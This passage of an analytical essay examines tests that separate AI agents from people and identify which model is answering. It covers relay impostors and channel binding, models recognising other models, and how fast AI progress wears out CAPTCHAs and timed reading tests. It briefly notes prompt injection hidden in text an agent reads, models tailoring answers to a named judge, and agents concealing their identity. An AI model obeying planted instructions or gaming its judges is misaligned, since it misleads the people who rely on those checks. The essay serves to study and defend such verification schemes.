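A more serious problem is that each agent has to read a long text from a stranger it hasn't yet verified. The stranger could hide instructions in the text, hoping the agent will follow them. Xu and colleagues consider only attackers who are trying to pass the test, not attackers who set it.

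### An impostor between two honest agents

An impostor could also relay the questions, like the novice playing two grandmasters. It would pose as the airline to the travel firm's agent and as the travel firm to the airline's agent, and pass each agent's questions and answers to the other. Both honest agents would answer correctly, so both would conclude that the impostor is an agent.

Timing is unlikely to reveal a relay. Even a detour from London to Sydney and back adds much less time than the variation in Claude Code's response times in the one-way trial. An impostor that only wanted to pass the reading test would gain little from a relay, since it could rent a model instead. A relay is more useful when the answer is supposed to come from a particular party and the impostor needs that party's signature.

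The established defence is channel binding, which ties an answer to one connection. When two machines open a TLS connection, each contributes fresh random data, and both calculate the same secrets from it. They can then derive a value specific to that connection without sending it. The prover signs its answer together with this value. The verifier calculates the value itself and rejects the answer if the signature covers a different one.

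The impostor in the middle has two connections, each with a different value. The airline's agent signs the value for its connection with the impostor, but the travel firm's agent expects the value for its own connection with the impostor. The impostor can't sign the expected value without the airline's key, so the travel firm detects the relay without a clock, however fast the relay is. In 2014 researchers found a way to defeat channel binding in older versions of TLS by making two connections share the same value. Engineers have since fixed the flaw.

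In Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major tie the signature to the receiving site's name, which is a looser binding than tying it to the connection. Many websites sit behind a proxy that ends the visitor's connection and opens another to the site, so a signature tied to the first connection would fail at the second. With their method, the airline's site would reject a request signed for the impostor's site, but someone who copies a request signed for the airline can still reuse it there.

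The two-way reading test has no such protection, because its answers are short unsigned strings such as "PFK1". Adding the connection's value to an unsigned answer wouldn't help, since the impostor could replace that value. Xu and colleagues suggest using identity protocols after the test to link the result to a lasting identity. This is safe only if the agent signs its test answers with the same key and over the same connection. Otherwise one party could present the key after another had passed the test.

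Channel binding doesn't help if the key's owner cooperates with an accomplice, because the owner can sign whatever value the accomplice asks for. A person with a valid key could also send each reading question to a rented model, sign the answers, and type the rest of the conversation by hand. The signature would show that the key's owner sent the answers over this connection, but not who or what worked them out.

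### Can a model recognise another model?

An agent might instead try to identify the model it is talking to from the conversation. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, call this ability interlocutor awareness. They collected answers from nine models on six kinds of task, including mathematics, news summaries and moral questions. In the main tests, a model acting as judge read one answer at a time and chose which of five model families it came from, or said that it couldn't tell.

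The table gives F1 scores from one of their comparisons, in which two GPT models and two Claude models were the judges. Shuffling the options changed no score by more than 0.07.

| Judges | GPT texts | Claude texts | DeepSeek texts | Llama texts | Mistral texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude models | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that models reliably recognise their own family, and many of the judges did identify over 90% of their own family's texts. But a judge could also achieve that by naming its own family nearly every time. Two of the nine models belonged to the GPT family. If all nine appeared equally often, a judge that always answered "GPT" would be right about every GPT text and wrong about the rest, which gives an F1 score of

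2 × (2/9 × 1) / (2/9 + 1) ≈ 0.36

This is slightly higher than the GPT models' actual score, so their apparent self-recognition may be little more than a tendency to answer "GPT". In an example from the paper, Llama 3.3 similarly attributes a summary by Claude to Llama. The Claude models did seem to recognise something, because repeating a single answer can't produce good scores for three families.

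The judges did worse with models released after their own training data ended, naming the right family 14.9% of the time, compared with 33.8% for models released earlier. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time. This is a serious limitation for agents, which will often meet models newer than their own.

Identifying the exact model was harder still. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified which model had written a piece of code between 0% and 26% of the time, depending on which of four models wrote it. All four were released before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training cutoff.

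All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Choi and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning were somewhat better at recognising other model families. They also noted that a model with web access could look up the habits of newer families.

An agent may also have reasons to hide which model it uses. When Choi and colleagues told models which model would judge their answers, most wrote answers that did better with that judge. When models tried to talk another model into producing harmful content, telling them which model it was made no significant difference overall.

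An agent trying to identify which model another agent runs on would probably do better with a purpose-built test, such as Parikh's 40 everyday questions, than with its own impression.

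## How fast do gains in AI speed and ability wear these tests out?

Choi and colleagues used models as judges, and these did worst at judging models newer than themselves, so the test got a little weaker with every new release. Other tests last much longer. How long a test lasts depends on what prevents the wrong party from answering correctly in time.

| What holds the wrong party back | Tests that rely on it | Has it moved? |
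|---|---|---|
| The speed of light | Distance bounding | No |
| Human reading, typing and reaction speed | Reverse CAPTCHAs | No, but people can use tools |
| The best known algorithm | Time-lock puzzles, timed checksums | Occasionally, without warning |
| The speed and cost of hardware | Proof of work, time-lock puzzles | Yes, for decades |
| Tasks that people do better than models | CAPTCHAs | Yes, sometimes within months |

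A distance-bounding protocol from 1993 sets the same limit on distance today. Human speed has been almost as stable. Xu and colleagues use a human reading speed of 238 words a minute from a 2019 review and a reaction time of about a third of a second from a 1994 review, and neither figure is likely to have changed.

Algorithms improve less predictably than hardware. Nobody has published a way to skip steps in repeated squaring since Rivest and colleagues proposed it in 1996, but researchers broke the delay function MinRoot within two years. Hardware forecasts can still be badly wrong. LCS35, a puzzle designed to take 35 years, was solved after 20. The bottom row has changed fastest, and AI progress affects it most directly.

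### How quickly a model can answer

A model's answering time is roughly the number of tokens it writes divided by the number it can write per second, so a model can answer sooner by writing faster or by writing less.

The available figures don't show a clear increase in speed, but they cover different models, so they can't establish a trend. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) cites 2024 measurements in which the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents per million tokens. The 8B version ran at about 400 tokens a second for 20 cents per million. Xu and colleagues (2026) put the usual range for language models at 50 to 200 tokens a second.

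Erdil also explains why money alone can't make a model arbitrarily fast. To produce each token, the GPUs have to read the model's weights from memory. Sharing the weights among more GPUs shortens the reading, but the GPUs must then exchange results several times in each layer of the model, and this takes longer when there are more of them. In a simple version of his model, the time per token is

2 μs × E × (√G − 1) + W / (G × B)

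where G is the number of GPUs, E the number of exchanges per token, W the size of the weights and B the speed at which one GPU reads its memory. Llama 3 70B needs 320 exchanges and has 140 gigabytes of weights, and an H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second. Four H100s would then take about 11 milliseconds per token, 26 would take 4.2, and 100 would take 6.2. The best speed is therefore about 240 tokens a second at any price. At that speed each token costs about three times as much as at the cheapest setting. Faster memory would raise this limit, and so would speculative decoding, which the formula leaves out.

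There is better evidence that models now finish tasks sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took roughly 40 minutes per task on a set of computer-use tasks, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. These times come from simulations of delay and cover the whole task, so they don't show how fast either model writes. Some of the gains come from software. On another benchmark, OpenAI reports a 1.9-fold speed-up from Astra combined with an improved harness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, says the newer models get better results with fewer output tokens.

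The price matters for tests meant to make abuse expensive. The challenges in *Proof-of-Agentness* used an average of 1,647 tokens. At 2024 prices for the two Llama models, a thousand challenges would cost between 33 cents and $1.50.

### Task length is a poor guide

The best-known measure of growing AI ability is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

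The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

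The horizon is given in the hours a person would need for the task, so it doesn't measure the model's speed. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish such a task in 20 minutes or in two days.

METR's time horizon also does not show which short tasks a model will fail. In spring 2025, models could already do many hour-long software tasks, but the best agents in *Open CaptchaWorld* trailed people by 53 percentage points on puzzles that take well under a minute. An operator who relied on METR's trend would have retired those puzzles too early.

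Other measures suggest that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. A separate METR report on Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times.

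Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's results are consistent with this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

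A website can't make much use of these weaknesses. It has to mark thousands of answers a minute without an expert, so it needs tasks whose answers a program can check. Those are the easiest tasks for developers to train models on, because a program can also mark the practice attempts.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, shows how quickly a human advantage can disappear. People could solve every game, working out the rules and the goal from a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions.

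Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. An agent that scores below 1% may therefore have solved more than 1% of the games, but very inefficiently.

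ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tests models with two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted one also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best leading model | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
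| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first two rows come from Zeng and colleagues, the third from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

If a website had adopted these games as a CAPTCHA in March, a good score would have been strong evidence that a person was playing. By early September, little more than five months later, it would have been almost no evidence, because GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Rejecting suspiciously efficient players wouldn't have helped for long, since a program can waste a few moves on purpose.

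The official scores would also have made the website look safer than it was. In July the best verified score was still under 8%, but that month Zeng and colleagues reported 95% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had scored 13% on them in ARC Prize's own test. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. ARC Prize hadn't verified the result, and the harness reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Still, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also found a large improvement without changing the model, by retaining its reasoning and condensing long conversations.

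An attacker can choose the best harness, so a website trying to keep programs out should have judged its safety in November by the 100%, not the 70.3%. A service trying to admit AI agents can't assume the best harness, because honest agents run in whatever harness their owners use. The service may reject GPT-6.2 Astra in one harness over a task that the same model does perfectly in another.

The cost of running a model would have protected the website for longer than the difficulty of the games did. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. Even if that covered a hundred games, each would cost nearly $190, and an attacker could pay a person much less to play. But more capable models can also be cheaper to run. With the standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 to run at medium reasoning effort but $26,098 at maximum effort, because it finished the games in fewer actions.

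ARC Prize uses ARC-AGI-3 to measure the remaining gap between AI and people's ability to learn new skills. Nobody built it as a security test, so none of this makes it a failed one. Models that close the gap give the foundation the information it wanted, whereas a CAPTCHA that models could solve as well as people would be letting bots in.

### Does the gap widen as models speed up?

Reverse CAPTCHAs might benefit from the same progress. Xu and colleagues argue that the asymmetry behind aCAPTCHA, their timed reading test, "strengthens over time" because models keep getting faster and people don't.

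This is right for a person working alone. By their figures, a person takes about 21 times as long as their agent, and would take about 42 times as long if the agent doubled its speed.

But a faster model also speeds up anyone who uses it. Suppose a person needs 10 seconds to copy the passage into a chatbot and paste the answer back. If the model takes 7.1 seconds, the total is 17.1 seconds, which is over the test's 15-second limit. With a model twice as fast, the total is about 13.6 seconds, and the person passes. If the limit stays the same, more people can pass this way as models get faster.

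The operator could cut the limit to 8 seconds. That would exclude this person again and still admit the faster agent, but it would also exclude honest agents whose owners hadn't upgraded. And the person could still give the whole test to an agent.

### Smaller models catch up

Progress also undermines tests that use a hard task to identify a strong model. On Ding and colleagues' spatial puzzles, for example, a small model matched the far larger Kimi K3 after training on similar puzzles. A customer who used the puzzles to check that a gateway was supplying Kimi K3 could have received the small model without noticing.

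ARC Prize's competitions give some idea of how long it takes for systems that anyone can run to match a leading model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 at the start of September. Three months later, according to Faisal, ARC Prize announced that the competition's winner had scored 72.56% with open-source software that runs offline. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year. A model with 76 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3 70B, reached 36% on that benchmark's public leaderboard.

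These comparisons are rough because the competitions and the tests of commercial models use different sets of hidden puzzles. The entrants also built their systems for these benchmarks, so the results don't show that a small model had caught up with GPT-6 Astra in general, though catching up on one test is enough for someone who only wants to pass that test.

### Moving the limit

Bitcoin has the best-known method for keeping a computational test up to date. Its proof of work is meant to take the whole network about ten minutes per block of transactions. After every 2,016 blocks, the software compares the time they took with the intended two weeks and adjusts the difficulty. If they took one week, the difficulty doubles. This has kept working as hardware has improved enormously, but it long ago made mining on a home computer pointless.

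Owners of slow computers can still send and receive bitcoins because other people do the mining. But a website that uses Anubis makes every visitor's device solve a puzzle. Raising the difficulty by one step makes the average wait 16 times longer for everyone, which matters a lot to someone with a slow phone but hardly at all to a crawler with a graphics card.

Tests of ability usually need new tasks rather than new thresholds. Newsroom America reports that METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its collection. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and, according to Faisal, hopes to launch it in early 2027. A research organisation can take months to build a replacement test, but a website needs a new CAPTCHA as soon as the old one fails.

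A deadline is easy to change, but there may be no new value that works well. A website for people can't keep shortening its time limit as programs get faster, because it would soon exclude its own visitors, starting with the slowest, many of whom are older people.

For aCAPTCHA, Xu and colleagues propose setting the limit as a fraction of the time a person would need:

τ ≤ α × (reading time + thinking time + answering time)

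where the safety margin α is less than 1. Their 15-second limit corresponds to an α of about 0.1. Because the formula depends on human speed, the operator has no need to shorten the limit when models get faster.

An operator can also widen the margin between people and models by lengthening the passage. By one set of estimates, doubling an average passage would add more than two minutes to a person's reading time and less than a second to a model's. A longer passage is easier on slow agents than a shorter deadline, but every agent has to pay to process the extra text, and it does little to stop a person who uses a chatbot.

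Xu and colleagues recommend calibrating the deadline across different agents, providers and regions to avoid shutting out slower agents. Even a modest cut to 7 seconds would have made the only agent in their trial, Claude Code, late in slightly more than half its rounds. If the rounds were independent, it would have met the deadline in all three rounds only about one time in eight, even with every answer right.
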